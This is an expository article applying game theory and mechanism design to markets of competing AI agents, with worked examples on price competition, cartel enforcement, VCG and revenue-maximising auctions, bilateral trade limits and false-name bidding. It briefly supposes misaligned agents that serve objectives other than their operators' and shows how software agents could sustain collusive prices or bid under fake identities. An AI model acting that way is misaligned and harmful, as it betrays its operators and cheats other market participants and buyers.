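# Mechanism Design and Multi-Agent Economics as Tools for Modelling Competing AI Agents

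## Competing AI agents and the economic ideas used to model them

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions, such as prices, bids, messages or purchases, on someone's behalf without approval for each step. Its operator is the person or company it acts for, who receives the gains and losses. Economic theory calls this party the principal. An AI firm is a real or simulated firm in which one or more AI agents make the business decisions, not a company that develops AI.

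When AI agents run by different operators compete in a market, each agent's earnings depend on what the others do. Multi-agent economics, which rests largely on game theory, studies what happens when many self-interested participants interact under given rules. Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that would lead such participants to it. A mechanism, such as an auction, is any set of rules that determines an outcome and payments from participants' messages or actions.

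Economists have long used software agents in model markets. In agent-based computational economics, these agents followed fixed rules (*Diagon*, 2026). More recently, researchers have placed language models in roles first developed for human participants: subjects in behavioural experiments, players of standard games, negotiators, consumers and firms. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a similar shift in commercial products, from AI as a tool that a firm adds to its production to agents that take a general instruction, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and enter into transactions by themselves. They also cite OpenAI's five-stage scale, in which the third stage is agents that act for a user over several days and the last is systems that can function as whole organisations.

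### How far models of people carry over

Hadfield and Koh ask how well economists' models of humans predict the behaviour of artificial agents. There is good reason to expect that they do, because engineers build AI agents to achieve objectives given the available actions and information, and economists describe a rational person in the same terms. In several experiments that Hadfield and Koh cite, language models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much each outcome is worth to them. When they did not, they sometimes showed the same biases as people.

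Hadfield and Koh still reject the conclusion that economists need only relabel their models. Other experiments cast doubt on whether language models have stable preferences, and few researchers have studied how language models form beliefs, let alone beliefs about what others believe. The test scores available to Hadfield and Koh were also poor. GPT-4 Turbo, the top model in a 2024 test of economic reasoning in strategic settings, did only 33% better than guessing. That figure is now out of date, and Hadfield and Koh warned that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

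Their argument about equilibrium has held up better because it does not depend on how capable a model is. When AI agents shop for consumers and sometimes buy the wrong thing, prices still reflect what people want if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Prices stop reflecting what people want if many agents lean towards the same marketplace or a third party manipulates the agents. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time, so the independence assumption is doubtful. Small errors can also matter in a model by Liang that Hadfield and Koh summarise, where AI "clones" search an unlimited population for partners for the people they represent. If a good match depends on enough characteristics, slight errors in the clones leave people worse off than if they had met just two candidates in person.

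*AI Agent Economics* (2026) goes further and objects to treating AI agents as approximations of humans. Its experiment gave agents limited resources, a need for energy and opportunities to produce, but no explicit economic instructions. The agents produced and exchanged resources, supported one another for a time and negotiated over access to opportunities. However, the scarcity was built into the environment. The result is evidence about whether such agents will trade, but much less about whether a model of human traders would have predicted the terms of those trades.

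### Prediction, design and benchmarks

How much this dispute matters depends on what economics is used for. A prediction of what agents will do, such as the price two pricing agents will settle on, is only as reliable as its assumptions about the agents.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that we can still choose the rules and incentives of agent markets before those markets take shape. In one of its scenarios, research agents from different organisations pay each other for access to proprietary tools and data. Market designers need assumptions about behaviour, but good rules can reduce how much they must assume. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) gives the example of the clearinghouse that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals. Its rules allow the organisers to tell applicants that it is in their best interest to rank hospitals in their true order of preference.

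Economics also supplies benchmarks, which are useful even when nobody expects the agents to behave as the theory assumes. If two simulated sellers settle at a price of 5, a researcher learns little from that price without calculating what competing firms and a cartel would each charge in the same market.

In all three uses, "objective" can mean what the operator wants, what the agent was told to do, or what its behaviour actually serves. A shop owner may want steady profit over many years and no trouble with the competition authority, yet instruct the agent to maximise profit this quarter. The agent may have learned in training to match whatever a rival charges, and may keep doing so even when that loses money. Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty of writing down what one wants with the incompleteness of contracts, which never cover every contingency. They add that although AI agents are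 optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A misaligned agent is one whose behaviour serves an objective other than its operator's. The calculations below assume that each agent is aligned and pursues its operator's profit.

### Games, strategies and equilibrium

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined a game by its players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and the payoffs each player receives from every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, such as a single price, a rule like "charge what the rival charged yesterday", or a lottery over several plans (a mixed strategy). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Nash proved that every game of this kind has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. A game can have several equilibria with different payoffs,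 so the concept does not always give a single prediction.

Holt and Roth restate the definition of Nash equilibrium as a test of whether anyone would want to reconsider if all players announced their strategies at the same moment. If nobody would, the strategies are in equilibrium. They also describe an equilibrium as consistent advice to all players, as an agreement that needs no outside enforcement, and as a point where players who keep adjusting to one another might settle. The last description matters most for software that learns by trial and error, but it is also the least certain to hold. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no adjustment process meeting a minimal set of requirements is guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium in every game. They conclude that the concept is an incomplete description of long-run behaviour.

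A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the other players do. Mechanism designers value dominant strategies because a player who has one does not need to predict what its rivals will do. Most pricing problems have no dominant strategy, as the following example illustrates.

### Two firms that compete in prices

Two firms sell similar products and have no costs. In each period a firm sells

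12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

units. If it raises its price by 1 it loses 2 units of sales, and its rival gains 1 of them.

A firm that charges p while its rival charges r earns a profit of p × (12 − 2p + r). For a fixed r, profit peaks where its slope, 12 − 4p + r, equals zero, so the firm's best reply is p = 3 + r/4. The best price depends on r, so neither firm has a dominant strategy. The Nash price, at which both firms are at their best reply, solves p = 3 + p/4, which gives p = 4. At that price, each firm sells 12 − 8 + 4 = 8 units and earns 32.

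If the firms choose prices together, each sells 12 − p units at a common price p and earns p × (12 − p). Earnings are greatest at the cartel price, p = 6, where each firm sells 6 units and earns 36. This price fails the announcement test because the best reply to 6 is 3 + 6/4 = 4.5. A firm that cuts its price to 4.5 sells 12 − 9 + 6 = 9 units and earns 40.5, while the rival that stays at 6 sells only 4.5 units.

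| Own price | Rival's price | Own sales | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 9 | 40.5 | 27 |

If the firms could charge only 4 or 6, the low price would be a dominant strategy. It earns 40 instead of 36 against a rival charging 6, and 32 instead of 24 against a rival charging 4. Both firms would therefore choose 4 and earn 32 each, although they would earn 36 each if both chose 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a type of game that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood first tested on people at the Rand Corporation in January 1950. Players in that experiment and many later ones often cooperated to some degree. Holt and Roth still consider the equilibrium informative because it explains why such cooperation is hard to maintain.

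So far, each firm has known everything about the other. In many markets, participants have private information about themselves, such as their costs or how much they value a good, which economists call their type. For any given rival's price, a firm with a cost of 2 per unit would charge 1 more than a firm without costs, and a rival that does not know the cost has to guess it. It can also be hard to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. An agent that maximises revenue sets the same price as one that maximises profit if neither has costs, but with a cost of 2 per unit, it charges 1 less than the profit maximiser would against the same rival price.

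Researchers can also score simulation outcomes on an index that sets the Nash equilibrium at 0 and the cartel outcome at 1. A common price of 5 scores (5 − 4)/(6 − 4) = 0.5. Measured by profits, which are 35 for each firm, the same outcome scores (35 − 32)/(36 − 32) = 0.75, so anyone reporting an index needs to state what it measures.

### Competition in quantities

The model above is a version of Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices and buyers decide how much to buy. In Cournot competition, firms decide how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take it all. Cournot's *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, published in French in 1838, imagined two proprietors who each own a spring. On the accepted account, which Magnan de Bornier sets out in *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"*, each producer assumes that the other will keep its output unchanged.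 Joseph Bertrand objected in an 1883 review that producers more plausibly take their competitors' prices as given. If the products are identical, Bertrand's assumption implies that the firms undercut each other until the price falls to cost.

In the two-firm market, the equilibrium price is a fifth higher when the firms compete in quantities than when they compete in prices, even though the buyers and products are the same. Solving the two demand equations for prices gives a firm that produces q units, against a rival's s, a price of 12 − (2q + s)/3. Its profit is greatest where 12 − (4q + s)/3 = 0. Setting q = s gives a quantity of 7.2, a price of 4.8 and a profit of 34.56 for each firm. A researcher who measured these firms against the Bertrand benchmark would compute a price index of 0.4 and might suspect collusion, although the firms were competing in quantities.

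### Why a cartel needs enforcement

In a single period, each firm has a reason to undercut the cartel price. Repetition can remove that reason, because a rival can respond tomorrow to a cut made today. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. It reflects impatience and the chance that the market will cease to exist. Suppose each firm charges the cartel price of 6 as long as both have always done so, and charges the Nash price of 4 forever after any cut.

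A firm that keeps to the cartel price earns 36 in every period, which is worth 36/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cuts earns 40.5 once and 32 in every later period, worth 40.5 + 32δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to 6 is at least as good when

36/(1 − δ) ≥ 40.5 + 32δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 36 ≥ 40.5 − 8.5δ, so δ must be at least 4.5/8.5, or about 0.53. The 4.5 is the immediate gain from cutting the price (40.5 − 36), and the 8.5 is the difference between the profit from cutting and the profit under punishment (40.5 − 32). At δ = 0.5, cutting is worth 72.5 and keeping to the cartel price is worth 72, so the cartel collapses. At δ = 0.6, cutting is worth 88.5 and keeping to the cartel price is worth 90. Firms discount profits less over shorter periods, so those whose software can respond to a price cut within an hour will usually have a δ close to 1.

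Enforcement means that rivals respond to a price cut in a way that makes it unprofitable. It distinguishes a cartel from prices that happen to be high. Two agents might each charge 6 whatever the other does, perhaps because neither has ever tried another price. Their outcome index would be 1, but either could cut its price to 4.5 and earn 40.5 in every period from then on. To tell this case from a cartel, an experimenter has to force one agent to cut its price and watch how the other reacts.

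### The folk theorem

The punishment in this example, a permanent return to the one-period equilibrium, comes from Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). It can sustain any common price between 4 and 8 as an equilibrium outcome, not just the cartel price, if the firms are patient enough. The same calculation for a common price p above 4 gives the condition δ ≥ 9(p − 4)/(p + 28). A price of 5 requires a δ of at least 0.27. A price of 7 requires at least 0.77, and at that price both firms earn less than they would at 6 while buyers pay more.

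Harsher punishments widen the range again. The worst one firm can do to the other is charge nothing, in which case the other's best reply is a price of 3, for a profit of 18. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in a two-player game without a fixed end, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above this minimum. In their construction, both players punish a deviation for a set number of periods and then return to the agreed path, and a player who fails to punish is punished in turn. The two firms could therefore remain at a price of 2 in equilibrium, earning only 20 each. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. They only partly help predict what AI agents will do, because they show that independent firms can sustain high prices but not which prices will come about.

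The result depends on several conditions that a simulation may not meet. If both firms know which period is the last, nothing can deter a price cut in that period, so both charge 4. Their behaviour in the second-to-last period therefore cannot affect what follows, so they charge 4 there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that a small doubt about whether the rival is fully rational can restore the wide range of outcomes in a long but finite game.

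Firms must also be able to detect a cut. A firm that sees only its own sales fall from 6 units to 4.5 cannot be sure whether its rival cheated or demand was weak. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the theorem to such cases. Its main condition is that deviations by different players have statistically different effects on what everyone can observe.

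The threat of permanent punishment may not be believable, because after a price cut it would leave each firm with 32 a period when a fresh start would give each 36. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) showed that in many games the prospect of such a fresh start limits how much cooperation players can sustain. If the firms returned to cooperation after one period at the Nash price, the firm that cut its price would lose 4, less than the 4.5 it had gained, so cutting would be profitable at any δ. Two periods of punishment would deter a cut only if δ were at least 0.67.

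Software may also be able to cooperate without playing a game repeatedly. Hadfield and Koh point to work by Tennenholtz on programs that can read one another's source code before they act. Such a program can cooperate only if its counterpart's code does the same, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played once.

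## What mechanism design proves about markets of self-interested participants

In the pricing examples, two firms looked for their best strategies under rules that neither had chosen. Mechanism design solves for the rules. *The design of resource allocation mechanisms* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 2011) treats the structure of the economic system as an unknown. The problem is to find a system that is better than the existing one by a criterion the designer has to specify.

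Leonid Hurwicz gave this problem a mathematical form in 1960. His definition of a mechanism covered messages that participants send to one another and to a message centre (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007). Auctions, ballots and posted prices all fit the definition, so economists could compare markets with many alternatives. At first they mostly compared how much information and computation each system needs, and set aside whether participants would send honest messages.

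Hurwicz took up that question in 1972 under the name incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting one's type truthfully is each participant's best choice. In the strong version, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. In the weaker, Bayesian version, it is best on average for a participant who expects the others to be truthful and knows the probability of each of their possible types.

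### The revelation principle

The revelation principle makes the search for the best auction manageable, even though a designer could invent auctions with any number of rounds, forms and side rules. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, in which participants only report their types, that has a truthful equilibrium with the same outcomes.

The proof is a short simulation argument. Suppose two bidders are in an auction where the highest bid wins and the winner pays its own bid. Each bidder's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. If the rival bids half its value, a bid of b (up to 50) wins with probability b/50, so a bidder with value v earns (v − b) × b/50 on average. This is greatest at b = v/2, so bidding half one's value is an equilibrium. Now let the seller use a direct mechanism, which asks both bidders for their values, halves the answers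 and runs the old auction on the results. A bidder with a value of 80 who reports 80 ends up with a bid of 40, which it would have chosen itself. Reporting 70 would produce a bid of 35, which it could have made in the old auction but which would have earned it less on average. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain that anyone with a reason to lie in the direct mechanism would have had a reason to lie to himself in the original game.

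In his lecture published by the Nobel Prize (2018), Roger Myerson credits several groups of economists, himself included, with independently finding the revelation principle in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Economists use it mainly in proofs, because if no truthful direct mechanism can achieve an outcome, no equilibrium of any other mechanism can either.

The argument for the revelation principle assumes that participants play the equilibrium, know their own types and can report any type they like. The last assumption is doubtful for agents of unknown capability, so analysing them requires a different version of the principle. The direct mechanism may also have other equilibria in which participants lie.

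### Collective choice without payments

Suppose nine firms vote on a shared technical standard. Four rank A first, B second and C last. Three rank B first. The other two rank C first, B second and A last. If every firm votes for its favourite, A wins with four votes. But if the two supporters of C vote for B instead, B wins with five, and they prefer B to A.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that voting rules that don't use chance cannot, in general, remove the temptation to misreport preferences. Mark Satterthwaite proved the same result independently in 1975. The textbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* states it for rules that always pick one winner from three or more alternatives and let voters rank them in any order. If every alternative can win, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.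 Gibbard derived this from a more general theorem about any mechanism with three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, which shows that some participant with some preferences has no dominant strategy.

The proof relies on Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem. Arrow's theorem is about rules that produce a complete collective ranking, but a group often needs only a single winner, as Demuynck (2026) points out in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*. The proof therefore builds a ranking from a voting rule that nobody can manipulate. It moves two alternatives to the top of every ballot, keeps each voter's order between them, and records which one wins. Repeating this for every pair produces a collective ranking. Because nobody can manipulate the rule, the ranking of each pair depends only on how voters rank those two alternatives, and Arrow had proved that only a dictator's ranking both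 meets that condition and respects unanimous preferences.

The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the options. If five firms vote on the size of a joint budget and each prefers amounts closer to its own ideal, choosing the middle of their reported ideals gives no firm a reason to lie. With ideals of 1, 2, 5, 7 and 9, the budget is 5. The firm that wants 7 can change the result only by reporting less than 5, which would move the budget further from 7. Payments are another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, because a designer can then assume that everyone would rather pay less.

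### The Vickrey auction and the VCG mechanism

William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) began with the economist Abba Lerner's suggestion that a state agency might restore efficiency in imperfectly competitive markets, though Lerner had not made clear how. The schemes Vickrey analysed included a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

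Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in this auction. A bidder's own bid determines whether it wins, but its rivals' bids determine the price. If it overstates its value, the only wins it adds are at prices above that value. If it understates its value, it loses some profitable wins and pays no less for the rest.

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea in the early 1970s to any number of goods and to collective decisions. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, participants report what every possible outcome is worth to them. The mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each participant pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

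payment = (highest total the others could have had without this participant) − (total the others have in the chosen outcome).

In an auction of two computing slots, firm 1 values the pair at 10 and firm 2 values it at 8, and a single slot is worth nothing to either. Firm 1 wins both. Without firm 1, firm 2 would have won slots worth 8 to it, but now it gets nothing, so firm 1 pays 8 and gains 2. Firm 2 pays 0 because firm 1 would have won both slots without it.

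| Bids of firm 1 and firm 2 | Winner and payment | Gain of firm 1 | Gain of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 (both truthful) | Firm 1 pays 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 and 8 | Firm 1 pays 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 8.50 and 8 | Firm 1 pays 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 and 8 | Firm 2 pays 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | Firm 2 pays 10 | 0 | −2 |

Neither firm can do better than by bidding truthfully. The general proof uses the same idea. The first term of the payment does not depend on what the participant reports. The participant's payoff, which is its own value minus the payment, therefore equals its value plus the others' reported values, minus a constant. If the participant reports truthfully, the mechanism maximises that sum, so a lie cannot leave the participant better off.

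The proof assumes that each participant's gain equals its value minus its payment, which economists call quasi-linear utility. VCG also does not guarantee any level of revenue, and in some markets, such as one with a single buyer and a single seller, its payments do not balance.

### Auctions that maximise revenue

A seller usually wants the most money, not the most value for the bidders. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, found the auction that gives a seller the highest expected revenue from one object. Let F(t) be the probability that a bidder's value is t or less, and f(t) the density of values at t. Myerson assigns each bidder the score

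c(t) = t − (1 − F(t))/f(t).

If this score rises with t, the seller should give the object to the bidder with the highest score, or keep it if no score exceeds what the object is worth to the seller.

The subtraction accounts for the profit a seller must leave bidders so that they report their values honestly. If the seller lets a bidder with a value of 60 win more often, it collects more from that bidder but must leave more profit to every bidder with a higher value, since those bidders could otherwise gain by claiming a value of 60. Myerson showed that after this subtraction, expected revenue equals the winner's expected score, provided the object is worthless to the seller and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing.

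For values between 0 and 100, all equally likely, the score is 2t − 100, which is positive only when t is above 50. The auction that raises the most revenue is then Vickrey's with a minimum price of 50. With two bidders, the minimum price raises average revenue from 33.3 to 41.7, but in a quarter of cases nobody buys, even though both bidders value the object more than the seller does. The average value the auction creates falls from 66.7 to 58.3. Because the rules that maximize revenue do not maximize efficiency, a researcher has to decide which of the two to judge a simulated auction by.

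When bidders differ, the seller may even prefer the one with the lower value. For example, if bidder A's value lies between 0 and 100 and bidder B's between 0 and 60, a value of 70 gives A a score of 40 and a value of 55 gives B a score of 50, so B wins. This handicap discourages A from pretending to have a low value.

The same calculation yields the revenue equivalence theorem. Expected revenue depends only on who gets the object in each case and on what a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain. Without a minimum price, the pay-your-bid auction and Vickrey's auction both give the object to the bidder with the higher value, so both bring in 33.3 on average.

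These results require independent values and risk-neutral bidders, who care only about their average gain. Myerson showed the importance of independence with an example in which two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100, usually the same one. The seller can require any bidder who claims a value of 10 to take a side bet, which pays the bidder 15 if the other bidder's value is 10 and charges 30 if it is 100. On average, an honest bidder breaks even on the bet, while a bidder with a value of 100 who lies loses 15, which exactly cancels the gain from lying. The seller then collects the full value of the object, 70 on average, and the bidders gain nothing on average. If AI agents estimate values with the same underlying model and data, their estimates will probably be correlated too, and a benchmark that assumes independence would understate what a seller could extract from them. Myerson noted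 two weaknesses of the scheme: it relies heavily on risk neutrality, and it has a second equilibrium in which both bidders always claim the low value.

### One buyer and one seller

In an ordinary sale, both sides have private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite modelled this with a seller and a potential buyer who each know only their own value for an object. Trade is efficient if the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. They proved that no mechanism can guarantee efficient trade if participation is voluntary, no outsider contributes money and the ranges of the two values overlap. By the revelation principle, the result covers all forms of haggling as well as formal auctions.

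The proof is short when values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value v trades whenever the seller's value is lower, which happens with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher value could report v and gain more than this buyer by the difference in their values each time it traded. For buyers to report honestly, their expected gain must therefore rise with their value at the rate v. This gives a buyer with value v an expected gain of v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must gain 1/6 on average. Together they must gain 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

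VCG requires exactly this subsidy. The buyer pays the seller's value, the seller receives the buyer's value, and the sponsor pays the difference. The sponsor's average payment therefore equals the average gain from trade.

Without a sponsor, the best feasible mechanism lets the two trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It captures 9/64 of a unit on average, or 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. A simple bargaining game reaches this limit. The buyer and seller name prices simultaneously, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Chatterjee and Samuelson had found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 then asks for 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48, so they miss a trade worth 0.2.

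The table compares this mechanism with two others. In one, the price is fixed at 1/2 and the parties trade if both accept. In the other, a profit-maximizing broker who controls the only channel between them lets them trade only if the gap is at least 1/2.

| Rule | Probability of trade | Average gains | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade (needs a subsidy) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
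| Best mechanism without a subsidy | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Profit-maximising broker | 1/8 | 1/12, half of it for the broker | 50% |

The fixed price performs well for such a simple rule, and it gives both sides a dominant strategy. McAfee (2007) found in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that private information destroys at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

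The impossibility depends on details that a programmer can easily change by accident in a simulation. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then achieves every worthwhile trade, so a programmer who gives agents only a few possible values may never see the inefficiency that the theorem predicts. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia dropped the assumption of quasi-linear preferences and found that efficient trade is possible if risk aversion or the effects of wealth are large enough. Trade also approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, according to earlier results reviewed in the same paper.

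### Using the theorems in a simulated economy

A rule with a known equilibrium lets researchers test the agents. In Vickrey's auction, an agent with a value of 80 that bids 60 has made a mistake, whatever its rivals do. In a pay-your-bid auction, 60 might be a mistake or a sensible reply to aggressive rivals, and researchers can't tell which without knowing the rivals' strategies. Vickrey's auction is therefore better for testing whether an agent understands the rules, while the pay-your-bid auction is better for studying how it predicts others.

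If simulated agents exceed a limit that holds for every trading rule, something other than the rule must explain the result. Suppose buyers and sellers with uniform values capture 95% of the possible gains. The most that any equilibrium allows is 84%, so a cleverer way to bargain cannot be the explanation. The agents may have received a subsidy, learned each other's values or traded at a loss. They may also have been honest. Agents that name their true values and split the difference complete every worthwhile trade, but this is not an equilibrium. A seller with a value of 0 who faces an honest buyer can raise its average gain from 1/4 to 1/3 by asking for 1/3 instead of 0. Honest agents can therefore beat the limit only as long as their operators do not replace them with agents that exploit honesty.

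The best feasible result is also a fairer benchmark than the result possible with perfect information. Agents that achieve average gains of 0.12 capture 72% of what perfect information would allow, but 85% of the most any mechanism could deliver without a subsidy. Revenue equivalence offers a similar check for auctions. If agents with independent values generate much more revenue under one standard format than the other, they are not playing the equilibrium in at least one of them.

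### A proposal to auction resources among AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes dividing scarce resources among AI agents by auction. Each user would start with the same amount of virtual currency, which their agent would use to bid for computing power, proprietary datasets, specialised tools and priority in the task queue. The proposal draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair division is that nobody prefers anyone else's share to their own. Here, a user's share includes any unspent currency. Equal budgets are meant to offset the advantage of users with more capable agents.

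Bids in this scheme should ideally reflect how much each user wants a resource. Whether they do depends on the payment rule, which the proposal leaves open. If winners pay their own bids, agents have a reason to bid less than their users' values, and the agents that best predict their rivals' bids will gain the most from doing so. According to the paper, more capable agents may bid more effectively. A VCG auction would remove much of this advantage, because no agent, however capable, can do better than bid its user's true value. It would not address the paper's other concern, that capable agents may get more out of the same resources.

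Truthful bidding also requires a currency that participants want to keep. Suppose the two firms in the slot auction each receive 5 credits that they can spend on nothing else. Both bid all 5, although one values the slots at 10 dollars and the other at 8. A coin toss then decides the winner, and the average value to the winner falls from 10 dollars to 9. If agents could save credits for later auctions, they would again have a reason to bid less, and the proposal does envisage issuing new credits regularly. However, the value of a credit would then depend on future prices, which agents would have to forecast. If users could buy credits with ordinary money, the credits would have a clear value, but richer users could buy a larger share of the resources.

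Truthfulness and freedom from envy can also conflict. Suppose firm 1 still values the pair of slots at 10, but firm 2 now wants a single slot, which it values at 6, and a third firm wants a single slot, which it values at 7. The two smaller firms win because their total of 13 exceeds 10. Under VCG, firm 2 pays 10 − 7 = 3 and firm 3 pays 10 − 6 = 4. Firm 3 envies firm 2 because it pays more for an identical slot. A common price of 5.50 would pass Dworkin's test but would give firm 2 a reason to lie. If firm 2 reported a value of 3.50, the smaller firms would still win with a total of 10.50, and firm 2 would pay at most 3.50 under any rule that never charges more than the bid. The conflict disappears if every agent wants just one slot, because VCG then charges all winners the same price, the highest losing bid.

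Where organisations already own the datasets and tools, the Myerson-Satterthwaite limit applies to each sale between one owner and one buyer. It also applies to the paper's scenario in which one assistant pays another to give up a claim to a holiday rental, provided that claim is secure. An issuer of virtual currency could provide the missing subsidy by creating new credits, although this would dilute everyone else's. The paper also proposes that agent markets serve collective missions chosen by consensus and democratic processes. A vote among three or more missions is open to strategic voting, as Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed, unless the voters' preferences have some special structure.

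### Assumptions that the theorems share

Each theorem assumes that the designer knows what form preferences take, even if it does not know the participants' types. The slot auction assumes that neither firm cares what the other gets. If the firms instead competed for the same customers, and firm 2 would lose 4 in profits if firm 1 got the slots, firm 2 would pay up to 12 for slots worth 8 to it. Its bid would then reflect both the value of the slots and the value of keeping them from firm 1.

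Myerson also distinguishes uncertainty about tastes from uncertainty about quality. Agents bidding for a dataset may each know something about its accuracy, and an agent that learned of a rival's low estimate should lower its own. Truthful bidding is then no longer a dominant strategy in Vickrey's auction. Misjudging how likely different values are does less damage in Myerson's auction. The seller may set the wrong minimum price and lose revenue, but bidders still have no reason to misstate their values.

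The impossibility and design results above, except Gibbard and Satterthwaite's, rely on payments in something that participants value, usually at a constant rate and without a binding budget. They also rely on the designer to keep its word. An auctioneer who sees bids of 10 and 8 could invent a third bid of 9.99 and collect almost 2 more from the winner. A seller who fails to get the minimum price of 50 will be tempted to offer the object again for less, and bidders who expect this will wait. An operator that runs a marketplace in software can publish the code, but participants still have to trust that it runs the published version.

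Finally, the theorems assume a fixed number of participants whom the designer can tell apart. VCG calculates what would have happened without each bidder, which makes sense only if each participant bids under a single identity. Software agents can easily take on false identities. Many also learn to bid by trial and error instead of playing the equilibrium strategy from the start.

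## Where the theorems fail even for faithful software agents

The theorems can fail even if every AI agent serves its operator perfectly, because they describe participants who are hard to copy, work out their best strategy instead of learning it by repetition, and can calculate whatever the rules require.

### One bidder under several names

With honest bids, firm 1 won the auction of two computing slots, because the pair was worth 10 to it and only 8 to firm 2. But firm 2 could instead run two copies of its bidding agent under different names, each bidding 10 for one slot. The VCG mechanism then gives each copy a slot, because their bids total 20 and firm 1 bid only 10. Each copy pays the amount by which its presence reduces the other bidders' total value, as measured by their bids. That amount is zero, because the others' total would be 10 without the copy and is still 10 with it, since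 the other copy holds a slot for which it bid 10. Firm 2 therefore gets both slots for free, and the actual total value falls from 10 to 8.

The trick is risky, as the table shows. If both copies bid the same amount b between 5 and 10, each pays 10 − b, so firm 2 gains only if b is above 6. If a third firm wants a single slot, high bids can be very expensive.

| Firm 2's entry | Other bids | Firm 2 pays | Firm 2's gain |
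|---|---|---|---|
| One name, 8 for the pair | 10 for the pair | 0 (loses) | 0 |
| Two names, 10 each | 10 for the pair | 0 | 8 |
| Two names, 7 each | 10 for the pair | 6 | 2 |
| Two names, 5.50 each | 10 for the pair | 9 | −1 |
| Two names, 10 each | 10 for the pair, 9 for one slot | 18 | −10 |

Firm 2 therefore has to guess what its rivals will bid, which VCG was supposed to make unnecessary.

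*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) notes that bidding under several names is easier to arrange than collusion, because an extra e-mail address costs almost nothing. It proves that no rule for auctioning several goods can both always achieve the highest total value and make honest bidding under one name a dominant strategy.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose such a rule exists and two goods are for sale. A large buyer values the pair at 12 and a single good at nothing. Two small buyers each want one good and value it at 7. The small buyers must win, because 14 is more than 12. The rule cannot charge either of them much more than 5. A small buyer who valued the good at 5.01 would also have to win, and would refuse to pay more than 5.01. If the rule charged more than that to a buyer with a value of 7, that buyer could pretend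 to have a value of 5.01.

If one buyer who values each good at 7 replaces the two small buyers, it could enter under two names and get both goods for about 10, so the rule must also charge it no more than about 10 when it uses one name. If this buyer instead values each good at only 5.50, the large buyer should win, because 12 is more than 11. But the other buyer can claim to value each good at 7, get the pair for about 10 and gain about 1, so honest bidding is not a dominant strategy.

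Yokoo and colleagues showed that VCG is still safe from false names if bidders treat the goods as substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good never makes a bidder give up another whose price has not changed. Identical units of computing time qualify if each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The slot auction does not qualify, because each firm needs both slots.

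### Low revenue and collusion

Ausubel and Milgrom (2006), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, arrived at the same condition by asking why sellers hardly ever use VCG for several goods. In their example, one bidder would pay $2 billion for a pair of spectrum licences, and two others would each pay $2 billion for a single licence. The two others win and pay nothing, because neither one reduces the total value that the other bidders can get. If one of them stayed away, the seller would collect $2 billion. The paper considers this weakness decisive against VCG in most practical applications.

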